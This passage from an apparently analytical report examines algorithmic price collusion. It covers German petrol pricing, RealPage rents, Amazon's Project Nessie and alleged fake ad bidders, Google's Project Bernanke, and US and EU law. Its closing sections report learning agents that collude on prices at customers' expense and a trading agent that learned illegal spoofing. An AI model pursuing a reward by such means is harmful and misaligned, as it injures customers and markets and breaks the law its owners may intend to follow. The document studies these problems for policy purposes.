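The slow seller's best price is 0.457, and the fast seller's program responds with 0.419, both above the competitive price of 0.40. The slow seller earns 0.146 and the fast one 0.158, compared with 0.144 each under ordinary competition. The profit gain is only about 17 per cent, but it requires no threats or learning. The slow seller only has to understand that if it raises its price, the program will too.

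A difference in speed doesn't explain the German results well. Assad and colleagues found no significant increase in a station's margin when only its rival had adopted pricing software, which is when that difference should have mattered most.

Prices below the competitive level wouldn't rule out learned coordination either. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) reports that learning algorithms that set both prices and advertising can coordinate on such prices when searching takes customers a lot of effort.

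### A commercial repricer on trial

*Essays in Applied Microeconomics* (Bramante, 2024) describes an experiment that tested commercial pricing software in a live market. Bramante, Calvano and two others opened two seller accounts on an online marketplace and stocked them with a cheap product. They bought a repricer that its vendor advertised as artificial intelligence, set it to maximise profit, and let it compete against a program that always undercut its rivals.

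Price changes took five or ten minutes to appear, so a seller could beat this program. If the program undercut the seller's last price by one cent, the seller could stay cheapest by lowering its price by two cents each time. The researchers' own software, which used the bandit algorithm Exp3, came closer to this strategy than the commercial repricer did. It also won the featured position more often when the two competed directly.

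The experiment covered one product and one vendor, which doesn't disclose how its algorithm works. But the vendor's repricer lost to a bandit at short-sighted competition, so it is unlikely to have discovered price wars. The researchers found in simulations that software could learn a far-sighted strategy against the undercutting program at low cost, but they had not yet tried this in the live market.

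### Rents set by a shared adviser

Rent-setting software from the Texas company RealPage used private data from many landlords to recommend rents to each of them, according to ProPublica. A landlord who raises the rent loses some tenants to competitors, which normally limits the increase. Software that also advises those competitors can take their gains into account, so high rents don't require separate algorithms to learn anything about each other. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) cites a finding by Calder-Wang and Kim that a common rental algorithm takes competitors' profits into account. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) cites evidence that links such software to higher rents in the United States.

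RealPage and the US Department of Justice announced a settlement in November 2025, and a federal judge approved it in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). According to CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent*, the company admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to stop using competitors' private data to set current rents, and to train some of its models only on data at least a year old. The settlement did not resolve lawsuits by state attorneys general or a class action in Tennessee. In July 2026 the court issued a final consent judgment for LivCor, one of the landlords in the case (Mealey's).

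Neighbouring stations in the German petrol data may also have shared an adviser, since nobody knows whether they bought their pricing software from the same vendor. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of petrol-pricing software to find out.

### What a regulator would need to see

Four kinds of access would go a long way towards settling whether software such as that in Germany learned to defend high prices:

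| Access | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| **Logs of prices, inputs and random trials** | Did the software ever try undercutting, and did it lose money? |
| **The definition of the reward** | Do later profits count, so that a price war could matter? |
| **The update schedule** | Did the policy change during the year before margins rose? |
| **Permission to force price cuts at random times** | Does the rival respond to the cut itself, or to a change in costs that affects both? |

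The update schedule might be the quickest thing to check. If the software's pricing policy was the same a year after the station installed it, the software's learning did not cause the delay in Germany. If the policy changed, the logs would show whether the changes followed unprofitable price cuts.

Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities test algorithms in simulated markets before firms use them, and flag any that respond to a price cut with a trigger strategy. These tests could protect customers, but they wouldn't distinguish a learned strategy from a price-matching rule that a programmer wrote.

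*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* argues for audits that use observable data and don't require access to source code. An auditor would estimate a seller's swap regret, the profit it missed by not switching prices. Sellers that keep prices high through the threat of a price war would fail, because the audit holds the rival's response fixed, which makes undercutting look profitable. Synchronised bandit algorithms would fail for the same reason. The audit could therefore detect uncompetitive pricing but not show whether an algorithm had learned a strategy or made a mistake.

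Lawsuits can reveal internal records, as the case over Amazon's Project Nessie did. The RealPage settlement also provides for a court monitor, but its main restrictions concern the data the software uses, not how it learns. No authority has publicly reported forcing a learning algorithm to cut its price in a live market.

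## Pricing programs revealed in court: Amazon and Google

Lawsuits can reveal who designed a pricing program and what they expected it to do, which price data can't show. They have revealed such details about Amazon's Project Nessie, which raised prices in its online shop, and Google's Project Bernanke, which altered bids in advertising auctions. Much of this evidence comes from complaints, in which the accuser chooses and interprets the documents. Allegations in a complaint become findings only if a court accepts them after hearing the evidence.

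### Raising a price to see who follows

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and 17 states sued Amazon in September 2023, and a less redacted version of their complaint followed in November. It describes Nessie as a secret algorithm that worked in steps:

1. Amazon predicted on which products other online shops would follow a price increase.
2. It raised the prices of those products.
3. If the other shops followed, it kept the higher prices.

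The Wall Street Journal had earlier reported that if other retailers didn't follow Amazon's price change, the price went back to its usual level. Insurance Journal (2023) dates the first tests to 2010, when, according to the complaint, Amazon wanted to see whether other retailers tracked its prices.

This can be profitable even if rivals seldom follow. Suppose a shop buys a toy for $15 and sells 100 a week at $20, for a profit of $500. If it charges $22 while its rival stays at $20, it sells 60 and earns $420. If the rival also goes to $22, it sells 90 and earns $630. A failed one-week trial costs $80, and a successful one adds $130 in every week that the higher price lasts. If the higher price lasts ten weeks, the trials at least break even if the rival follows about one time in sixteen. Good predictions of when the rival will follow save the cost of failed trials, and fewer customers see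 a price that is out of line with other shops.

The FTC alleges that Nessie took over $1 billion from Americans between 2014 and 2019, Courthouse News reported. According to the complaint, quoted in ABC 17 News' *Amazon algorithm juiced prices, cost US consumers $1 billion*, Amazon estimated in 2018 that the program added $334 million a year to its profits, including nearly $57 million from books. The FTC also claims that Amazon switched Nessie off "during periods of heightened outside scrutiny" and back on when it thought nobody was watching, Entrepreneur reports.

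Amazon's spokesman, Tim Doyle, said that the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" the tool, and that Amazon stopped using it several years ago. He said Nessie was meant to prevent price matching from causing "unusual outcomes where prices became so low that they were unsustainable". Former employees gave The Wall Street Journal an example, which GeekWire summarises. When Target put a product on sale, Amazon and other shops matched the lower price. When the sale ended, they all kept the low price because they were still matching each other.

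Both accounts could be true of the same program. Raising a price and waiting for others to follow is a sensible way out of that trap, but it can also raise prices that were never unusually low. Amazon's profit estimate isn't enough to tell which account is right, because a return to normal prices would add profit too. The price history of each product would be more informative. If Amazon's explanation is complete, Nessie should mostly have acted after a sudden fall in price and stopped at about the earlier level. If it often went well past that level, or raised prices that had been steady for months, the FTC's explanation fits better.

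A judge has allowed the case to proceed, but at that stage a court assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would break the law. The FTC has not yet proved its account of Nessie at trial, which the court had scheduled for late March 2027.

### Copying prices to discourage discounts

The FTC's case also covers a separate Amazon algorithm that resembles the price-war strategies in the simulations more closely than Nessie does. The law firm BCLP says it copies price changes, up or down, that Amazon detects elsewhere. The FTC alleges that Amazon wanted to avoid a "perfectly competitive" market, in which rivals keep cutting their prices. The court held that the complaint plausibly alleges illegal monopolisation.

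A shop gains little from a discount if Amazon matches it at once, as with the price-matching rule described earlier. The FTC's complaint, as quoted by GeekWire, alleges that Amazon predicted "prices will go up" as a result of its conduct. The FTC also alleges that Jeff Wilke, the former head of Amazon's consumer business, believes the algorithm has worked as he envisioned, by disciplining retailers that offer discounts.

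If this is true, people at Amazon understood that price matching deters price cuts and wanted that effect. In a forced-deviation test, Amazon's price matching would look like learned punishment. It was doubtful that the Q-learning sellers aimed to deter price cuts. Here the aim would be clear, but an executive would have had it rather than the pricing program.

### How Project Bernanke changed the bids

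A publisher is a website that sells advertising space. When somebody opens one of its pages, a program called an ad server offers the space for sale, and an exchange auctions it to advertisers. Google owned an ad server called DFP, an exchange called AdX, and Google Ads, a service that bids for advertisers. Until 2019 AdX held second-price auctions, in which the winner paid the second-highest bid.

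Bernanke, which began in 2013, altered the bids that Google Ads sent to AdX. The fullest public description comes from a lawsuit by a group of states led by Texas. The states allege that Google held back the second-highest bid in some auctions, so that the publisher received less, but still charged the winning advertiser as if that bid had counted. Google allegedly pooled the difference and used it to raise its customers' bids in other auctions that they would otherwise have lost.

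Suppose advertisers A and B bid through Google Ads, and C bids through a competing service. Leaving aside Google's usual fees, two sales could go like this:

| | First sale | Second sale |
|---|---|---|
| **Bids through Google Ads** | A $10, B $8 | A $6, B $4 |
| **Bid through the competing service** | C $5 | C $9 |
| **Ordinary second-price auction** | A wins and pays $8 | C wins and pays $6 |
| **What Google does under Bernanke** | Holds back B's bid | Raises A's bid above $9 |
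| **What the publisher receives** | $5 | $9 |
| **What the winner pays** | A pays $8 | A pays $6 |
| **Change in the pool** | +$3 | −$3 |

The publishers receive $14 in total with or without Bernanke. If a single publisher made both sales, it would lose nothing, but if two publishers made one each, the first would lose $3 to the second. C loses a space it was willing to pay $9 for, and the space goes to A, for whom it was worth only $6. Google would benefit even if it kept none of the $3, because it earns a fee on a second sale and Google Ads looks better to advertisers when it wins more auctions.

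The states describe several later versions. Global Bernanke moved money between publishers, whereas the original balanced each publisher's pool separately. Bell allegedly reduced payments to publishers that didn't give AdX preferred access to their ad space. After AdX switched to first-price auctions in 2019, Google adapted the program and called it Alchemist.

Google has acknowledged that Bernanke existed and that it didn't tell publishers how the program worked, but it denies doing anything improper. It said that Bernanke used data on past bids to improve the chances of Google's customers winning, and that other buying services had comparable data. This defence has some force for the second sale in the example, since advertisers hire a bidding service to win auctions, but it doesn't explain why the money should come from a publisher that believed it was getting the second-highest bid.

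### A fee that changes with the competition

Dynamic revenue share worked on the other side of the auction, by changing AdX's fee. AdX normally kept 20 per cent of what the winning advertiser paid. If the advertiser was due to pay $10, the publisher would receive $8, and AdX would lose the sale to another exchange offering $8.50. By lowering its fee to just under 15 per cent, AdX could offer slightly more than $8.50 and win.

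In a later version, AdX could recover such discounts by taking more than 20 per cent on other sales. If the other exchange had offered only $6, AdX could have kept 30 per cent of the $10 and still won by paying the publisher $7. Both this program and Bernanke used money from easy sales to win contested ones. Bernanke changed advertisers' bids before they reached AdX, while dynamic revenue share changed only how AdX divided the payment with the publisher.

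Either scheme would be hard for a publisher to detect because it sees only its own side of the sale. A publisher could have checked for Bernanke by buying some of its own ad space through Google Ads and comparing what it paid as an advertiser with what it received as a publisher. It would have had to do this many times, because the gap could be unusually large in one auction and small or negative in the next.

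### What Judge Brinkema found and ordered

In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in a separate case, brought by the US Department of Justice and 17 states, that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges. She also found that Google had unlawfully tied its ad server, DFP, to its exchange, AdX, by requiring publishers that wanted live bids from AdX to use DFP.

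*A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) lists some of the policies behind the ruling. "First Look" let AdX buy a publisher's space before other exchanges could. "Last Look" let AdX see the best competing offer before making its own. "Unified Pricing Rules" stopped publishers from setting a higher minimum price for Google than for its competitors.

The April ruling did not find that Bernanke broke the law, so its legality remains unsettled. Brinkema rejected some of the government's claims (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Key Excerpts*), including the claim that Google had monopolised a third market, for services that buy ads on behalf of advertisers. Bernanke operated in that market.

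Dynamic revenue share is more closely connected to what Brinkema condemned. To cut its fee by just enough to win, an exchange needs to know the price it has to beat, and Last Look gave AdX that price. In the example, AdX would know to offer slightly more than $8.50 rather than guess. However, her finding that Google unlawfully tied its products doesn't depend on either program.

The government wanted Google to sell AdX and eventually DFP. Rijo (2026), in *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*, reports that on 2 September 2026 Brinkema refused to order a sale or to make Google publish the code that decides DFP's auctions. She ordered changes in Google's conduct instead. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Judge Rejects Google AdX Sale, Orders Access for Rivals*, these apply worldwide for six years and require AdX to send live bids to competing ad servers. A publisher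 should then be able to leave DFP without losing those bids.

The Department of Justice (2026) called this "substantial relief" and emphasised that Google must integrate its products closely with its rivals' products. Montoya thinks the decision changes very little for Google's monopolies. The department has not ruled out an appeal, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

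Better access for rivals addresses the tie between DFP and AdX, but it wouldn't reveal how Google Ads adjusts its customers' bids. Publishing the auction code would have helped outsiders check for something like dynamic revenue share, but it would have been less useful for finding a program like Bernanke, which adjusted bids before they reached the auction.

### Amazon's alleged fake bidders

On 31 August 2026 the FTC and 22 states sued Amazon again, this time over its advertising auctions. They allege that Amazon misled 1.2 million advertisers by promising competitive prices while inflating them (Anderson, 2026, *Federal Trade Commission and 22 states sue Amazon over inflated advertising prices*). Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions* puts the alleged overcharge at more than $20 billion, an average of about $17,000 per advertiser. The practice allegedly began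 in 2019 and continues today, according to Bell (2026) in *Amazon is sued by the FTC and 22 states*. Amazon says the FTC relies on a few simplified communications, and it calls the claim of a companywide effort to deceive "patently false".

The plaintiffs accuse Amazon of creating fake auction participants, according to TechRadar's *Amazon hit by lawsuit from FTC and 22 states*. In a second-price auction, a fake participant can raise the price without winning. If two advertisers bid $3.00 and $1.80 for a click, the first should win and pay $1.80. If the auctioneer adds a fake bid of $2.70, the first advertiser still wins but pays $2.70, which is 50% more. The auctioneer can see the highest bid, so it doesn't need a learning algorithm to decide how high the fake bid can go.

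An advertiser's auto-bidder would treat the fake bid as a real one. But if the fake bid is always 90 per cent of the highest real bid, an auto-bidder that tries different bids could discover that it pays less when it bids less. If it lowered its bid from $3.00 to $2.50, it would still win and would pay $2.25 instead of $2.70. In a second-price auction without the fake bid, it would pay $1.80 in both cases.

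Advertisers could test this by varying their bids at random and checking whether the price they pay changes with those bids. They would need many auctions, because real competitors' bids also vary. Amazon's auctions may also depend on factors such as each ad's relevance, so a fair test would have to keep the ad and the search term the same.

### Who found the strategies

People devised the main idea behind each program for which the records are detailed enough to tell, and software filled in the numbers:

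| Program | What people chose | What software worked out |
|---|---|---|
| **Project Nessie** | Raise prices, and keep them high if rivals follow | Which products rivals would follow |
| **Amazon's price copying** | Match competitors' prices | What competitors currently charge |
| **Project Bernanke** | Lower some bids to pay for raising others | How much to change the bids |
| **Dynamic revenue share** | Vary the fee to win close auctions | The fee for each sale |
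| **Amazon's ad auctions, as alleged** | Add fake participants | Not publicly known |

Nessie relied most on experiments. Amazon raised prices in a live market and watched how competitors responded, which is like a forced-deviation test with price increases instead of cuts. The results could show which products the strategy would work on. The software searched for those products, but people had already chosen the strategy.

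A learning algorithm could have found Nessie's rule. A Q-learning seller that sees its own and its rival's last prices would only have to learn to keep the high price when both charged it and return to the lower price when only its own was high. Its prices might look the same as Nessie's to an outsider. Internal records are therefore very important, because they can show that people chose an apparently learned strategy in a meeting.

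Bernanke is more like an auto-bidder tuned on past data. Its software could adjust to changes in other advertisers' bids, so the consequences of its adjustments affected their size, but not the scheme itself. If taking money from one auction to spend on another had stopped being profitable, Google's engineers would have had to replace the scheme, since nothing in the public description suggests that the software could have done so.

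The FTC alleges that Amazon, not the algorithm, paused Nessie when outsiders were watching and restarted it when they lost interest. The alleged pauses are therefore evidence about the company's goals rather than the software's. They are still the best evidence of sensitivity to consequences in any of these cases, because the decision to pause would have depended on much more than Nessie's effect on sales.

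These cases are good evidence of what firms are willing to optimise deliberately, but weak evidence that algorithms find strategies nobody intended. Google has acknowledged running Bernanke without explaining it to publishers, and Amazon doesn't deny using Nessie but disputes what it was for. A firm that deliberately builds such a program probably wouldn't remove a similar strategy if a learning algorithm found it and profits rose.

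### Which programs end up in court

Lawsuits reveal an unrepresentative sample of pricing programs. Plaintiffs look for evidence of intent, which is easiest to find in plans, emails and internal estimates. If an algorithm found a strategy by itself, there may be no such documents, and the firm's staff might not know about the strategy. Under American law, high prices are usually legal without an agreement between competitors, so a case about purely learned collusion would be hard to win and few plaintiffs would bring one. The lack of such cases is therefore poor evidence that learned collusion doesn't happen.

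Large companies are also more attractive targets for lawsuits. Government lawyers can justify years of work on a case over Nessie's alleged profits, but not on one over a pricing program that costs the customers of a few local shops $50,000 a year.

Even in a large case, what the public learns depends partly on secrecy rules and luck. GeekWire reports that the first public version of the FTC's complaint against Amazon had nearly four pages on Nessie but blacked out the amount it had supposedly taken from households. Bernanke became widely known in April 2021 because Google failed to redact a court filing properly. The filing revealed that Google had expected the program to bring in $230 million in 2013.

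Some records never reach the court. The FTC accuses Amazon executives of destroying more than two years of messages from an encrypted app, and Brinkema criticised Google for failing to preserve internal chats. Missing messages make it harder to prove what people intended, but they matter less for finding out whether software learned a strategy. Plaintiffs would need the same technical records as a regulator to find that out. Courts can order firms to hand these over, but plaintiffs have little reason to ask if an executive's email already proves their case.

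## Whether collusion is a proxy failure or the firm's goal faithfully pursued

On the FTC's account, Amazon wanted higher prices and built Project Nessie to get them. If a learning algorithm had found the same prices unaided, Amazon might well have been pleased with it. Collusion between pricing algorithms may therefore not be a proxy failure at all:

1. The firm rewards the agent for profit.
2. The firm wants profit.
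3. Collusion raises profit.
4. So an agent that learns to collude does what its principal wants, and the harm falls on customers.

In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) call a system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if it also takes account of harm to others. A colluding seller would be directly aligned but socially misaligned, like a factory that makes what its owner ordered but pollutes the river.

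The agent's instructions are the same whether it colludes or competes. Calvano and colleagues point out that a firm may tell its algorithm only to maximise profit, which sellers also have to do for competition to work. The argument is convincing for many firms, but each of its premises can fail.

### Profit that the reward doesn't count

A pricing agent's reward includes only profit that the firm measures and that arrives soon enough to count. Suppose the two sellers in Calvano and colleagues' market collude for a year at the monopoly price, each earning 0.338 a round instead of the 0.223 they would earn by competing, and that their high margins then attract a third seller that would otherwise have stayed away. All three end up charging the competitive price for three sellers, about 1.37, and each earns 0.120 a round.

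The original sellers gained 0.115 a round during the year of collusion, then lost 0.103 a round once the new competitor entered. After about 13 months with the competitor, they were worse off than if they had never colluded.

An agent with a discount factor of 0.95 can't take this into account. If it sets a price every 15 minutes, profits more than two days away have almost no weight in its objective. It would also struggle to learn about entry by trial and error, because a new competitor may appear only once or twice in the software's life. The agent has the same problem with lost goodwill, because a customer who resents a high price may drift away over several months, and it has no way to connect the lost sales with that price.

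However, human cartels form despite facing the same risks. Where a market is expensive to enter and customers have few alternatives, measured profit may cover nearly everything the owner cares about.

### Profit with or without the fines

Some firms want only lawful profit, while others treat legal penalties as a business cost. Suppose collusion would bring a retailer an extra $6 million over three years, with a one in ten chance of a judgment that costs $20 million. The expected cost is $2 million, so a retailer that cares only about money would expect to gain $4 million and should approve of the collusion. A retailer that refuses to break the law should object however unlikely a judgment is. A pricing agent rewarded for the profit on each sale would behave the same way for both retailers.

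The legal costs of a pricing method can also come long after the profits. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports that a federal court approved a settlement in the litigation over RealPage's rent-setting software. A landlord's rental income in the years under dispute would not have reflected that cost.

People within a firm can also have different goals. A pricing manager whose bonus depends on this year's margin may welcome a strategy that the company's lawyers would stop. The bonus is then another proxy, and the agent may pursue the manager's goal but not the shareholders'.

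### More profitable than what?

Collusion is usually more profitable than competition, but Epivent and Lambin found agents whose punishment of each other led to outcomes worse than competition, which no owner would want.

The synchronised bandits are a stranger case, because they don't learn that undercutting would pay. In the market with prices of 0.40 and 0.80, an owner who spotted the mistake could override the software and collect an extra 0.048 a round until the rival's bandit also lowered its price. Both would then earn 0.144 a round, 0.048 less than before the override. Ignoring discounting, undercutting therefore pays only if the extra profit lasts for more rounds than the low prices that follow.

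A patient owner might prefer not to fix the faulty software. The firm would then be keeping its price high for a strategic reason, even though its algorithm doesn't set prices strategically.

### Managers who never asked for it

Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, imagines two managers who each buy a learning program because its developer promises higher profits. Neither understands the program or knows that the other has bought one. Profits dip slightly, then climb, and both managers happily keep the software without knowing how it raised profits.

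A manager could even ask for something that sounds harmless. Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, had Google's Gemini decide how much two simulated firms should each make of two products. The firms each specialised in a different product within two rounds when the prompt emphasised efficient production, but had only partly specialised by round five when it emphasised dominating the competitor.

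Jain and Kiran treat the specialisation as a division of the market. This is weak evidence of collusion, because each version ran for only ten rounds, they don't report what happened to profits, and firms also specialise for legitimate reasons. But it illustrates how an instruction to be efficient could lead to less competition.

An algorithm can faithfully pursue a firm's goal by means the firm doesn't know about. Someone who hires a sales director doesn't expect to hear about every tactic, and would feel let down only by one they would have forbidden. Many firms would welcome learned collusion as long as it was legal, so whether it counts as a proxy failure depends heavily on the law.

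### Why American law usually permits tacit collusion

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts describe an agreement as a "meeting of minds", and Harrington explains that they almost always want evidence that the firms communicated. Firms can legally charge high prices, even if each keeps its price high because it expects a price war if it undercuts the others, as long as they reached that understanding only by watching each other's prices.

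The courts' reason is practical. Judge Stephen Breyer called such pricing undesirable, but asked how a court could order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions. Harrington adds that judges can't observe what managers are thinking, so they can seldom tell a collusive price rise from an ordinary response to higher costs.

Collusion through prices alone is even less likely to lead to liability when algorithms do it than when people do. The algorithms' managers didn't foresee the outcome, so they had no common plan. Harrington doubts that a court would accept that the programs themselves had a meeting of minds, and cites the philosopher John Searle's argument that a program can manipulate symbols correctly without understanding them. Some lawyers reply that programmers could build in compliance with the Sherman Act, but under current law that mainly means not exchanging messages,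 and a program that never sends a message can still learn to start price wars.

Fisher (2026), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, thinks courts could go further without new legislation. *New Technologies, Old Assumptions* notes that tacit agreements to fix prices are illegal in principle but that courts have made them very hard to prove. Richard Posner and others argued that a price rise is an offer, which competitors accept by matching it. Donald Turner, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, objected that courts had no workable remedy. As a judge in 2010, Posner wrote that raising a price in the hope that others will follow is not a violation.

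Fisher proposes banning competitors from sharing an algorithm that raises prices above the competitive level. This would suit a case like RealPage's, but two separately trained Q-learners share nothing that a court could ban. For those, Calvano and colleagues suggest ordering each firm to stop using an algorithm that has shown a strong tendency to collude. Unlike people's knowledge of how to collude, the software can be deleted.

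### Judging the pricing rule itself

Harrington would prohibit outright any pricing rule that supports high prices by rewarding rivals for keeping prices up and punishing them for cutting. A firm would be liable for using such a rule even if nobody there knew about it, so courts would not have to consider intent. He reasons that courts look for communication because they can't observe a manager's strategy, but they can inspect a program's.

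An inspector could read a Q-learner's rule from its table of values. With a neural network, the inspector would have to vary competitors' prices, hold costs and demand constant, and record how the program responds. Firms could run the same checks regularly to know whether they were complying. Harrington suggests that the FTC could bring such cases under its power to stop "unfair methods of competition", which doesn't require an agreement.

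To decide which rules to ban, researchers would run many learning algorithms in simulated markets and look for properties that appear when prices end up high but not when they end up competitive. They would then repeat the simulations without the suspect rules and see whether prices fell.

Harrington wants a test that flags collusive rules far more often than competitive ones. If collusion is rare, even a good test could do a lot of harm by flagging competitive programs. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 pricing programs collude, and a test flags 80 per cent of those and 4 per cent of the others. It would flag 16 collusive programs and about 39 competitive ones.

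Harrington expects few such mistakes, because the legitimate benefits of pricing software, such as estimating demand and responding quickly to costs, don't depend on influencing rivals. But a competitive seller also lowers its price when a rival does. In the market Hansen and colleagues study, a seller's most profitable price for a single round falls from 0.53 to 0.44 when its rival cuts its price from 0.80 to 0.53.

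A collusive rule differs mainly before the cut, when it keeps its price at 0.80 alongside its rival even though 0.53 would earn more in that round. The test would have to measure this forgone profit as well as the reaction to the cut, which requires a good estimate of demand.

The ban would also fail to cover the synchronised bandits, because they have no scheme of rewards and punishments. By Harrington's definition they aren't colluding, even though their customers pay the same high prices.

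### Recent rules on shared software

Lawmakers in California and New York have focused more narrowly on software that competitors share. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 325* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7882* (2025) took effect in December 2025. For the European Union and the United Kingdom, the table gives general competition rules that aren't specific to algorithms.

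| Jurisdiction | What the rule prohibits | Does it cover separate learners that collude only through prices? |
|---|---|---|
| **California** | Using or distributing a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing someone to adopt its recommendations | No |
| **New York** | Setting rents on the advice of software that coordinates landlords, or supplying such software | No |
| **European Union** | Agreements and "concerted practices" between firms that restrict competition | Usually not |
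| **United Kingdom** | Much the same as the EU rule | Usually not |

California defines a shared algorithm broadly, as any method that two or more parties use and that relies on competitors' data to influence a price. Alston & Bird (2025) note that even public data count, so many ordinary repricing tools could qualify. But using a shared algorithm is illegal only if conspiracy or coercion is involved. According to Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025), an earlier draft would have banned algorithms that use competitors' non-public data, but legislators dropped that ban. Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) adds that the law doesn't affect a firm's own proprietary tool.

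For learned collusion, the more important change may be that plaintiffs in California no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action when they file a case. More cases should therefore reach the stage where plaintiffs can demand internal records, though they must still prove a conspiracy to win. A companion law allows criminal fines of up to $6 million for companies.

New York's law is more explicit about what the user has to know. It covers landlords who act "knowingly or with reckless disregard", a standard quoted in Foley & Lardner's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025). A landlord who strongly suspects that the software coordinates rents can't avoid liability by declining to ask. Wilson Sonsini's *New York Prohibits Use of Pricing Algorithms for Rent-Setting* (2025) explains that the ban depends on whether the software performs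 a "coordinating function", which essentially means collecting data from several landlords, processing them and recommending rents or other terms.

In September 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan granted RealPage a preliminary injunction, finding the company "marginally" likely to succeed with its argument that the law restricts free speech (Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*). The order blocks enforcement of part of the law, and the state has asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*. In October 2025 a federal court dismissed a free-speech challenge to New York's separate rule that sellers must disclose personalised pricing, Clark Hill's *NY Algorithmic Pricing Act Withstands First Amendment Challenge* reports.

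Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union leaves a gap similar to the one in American law. *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion* (Brambilla, 2025) examines firms that unwittingly let self-learning systems coordinate prices without any agreement. The best-known British case, from 2016, was much simpler because people made the agreement. Amazon sellers agreed to fix the prices of celebrity posters and used software only to carry out that agreement (Bostoen, *Artificial Intelligence and Competition Law*).

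Harrington's later work gives European authorities a test for a different situation, in which competitors agree to adopt the same outside company's algorithm. Economic Policy's *Protecting consumers from AI-powered collusion* describes the two signs to look for: the algorithm's prices rise as more firms adopt it, and adopters charge more on average than other firms. This would be evidence of an agreement between people, whether or not the software had learned anything.

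### Would an informed principal have approved?

The disputed cases are easier to classify if we ask whether the principal would have approved the strategy knowing how it worked, what it would eventually cost and whether it was legal.

| Case | Principal | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Auto-bidder that pays for sales that would have happened anyway** | Advertiser | No |
| **Ad system that shows a job ad mostly to men** | Advertiser | No, if it wanted to reach both sexes |
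| **Seller that learns to collude** | Firm | Often yes, if it is legal |
| **Platform that alters its own auction** | Platform | Yes |

The auto-bidder is the clearest proxy failure. Advertisers who learn how little an ad adds have a financial reason to object, and some already pay for experiments or choose a different target for the bidder.

Whether the ad system's result was a proxy failure depends more on the client. Lambrecht and Tucker's advertiser wanted a gender-neutral audience and would have objected to a mostly male one. An employer that wanted only cheap clicks might have accepted it, at least until it learned of the legal risk. But if the platform had underestimated women's interest, even this employer would have objected, because it would have been losing clicks.

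Whether a colluding algorithm serves its firm's goal can depend on the law. If a legislature adopted Harrington's ban, a firm that wants only lawful profit would object to a strategy it now welcomes, and the same algorithm, charging the same prices, would no longer be serving the firm's goal.

Google's employees designed Project Bernanke, so Google approved of it. But publishers relied on Google's ad server to sell their space, which makes them principals too. If the states' allegations are right, some publishers received less than an ordinary second-price auction would have paid them. A publisher that knew this would be unlikely to approve, so the same program can serve one principal faithfully while failing another.

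The answer to the question is usually a guess, and firms have good reason to condemn collusion in public whatever they think of the profits. A firm's response after it discovers the strategy is better evidence. The firm might change the reward, replace the software, or carry on and say nothing.

### What a faithful case can still show

If a firm would have approved of its agent's collusion, the case isn't an example of a strategy that departs from what the firm wanted. It can still show that a learner finds methods the firm didn't specify. The Q-learning sellers, for example, learned in training to wage price wars that an owner might have welcomed but would otherwise have had to devise.

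The same kind of search can produce methods the owner would reject. Byrd's trading agent, also rewarded for profit, learned illegal spoofing. A law-abiding bank would be appalled by this and might be content with a legal price war, but the learning rule includes neither opinion.

Suppose that, in the pricing example, collusion becomes illegal and costs the firm an average of 0.15 a round in fines and damages. At the monopoly price, the firm's true profit is then 0.338 − 0.15 = 0.188, less than the 0.223 it would earn by competing, so the owner would want the collusion to stop. But if the agent's reward doesn't include the fines and damages, the agent still receives 0.338 and keeps charging the same prices as it would if the owner approved of the collusion.
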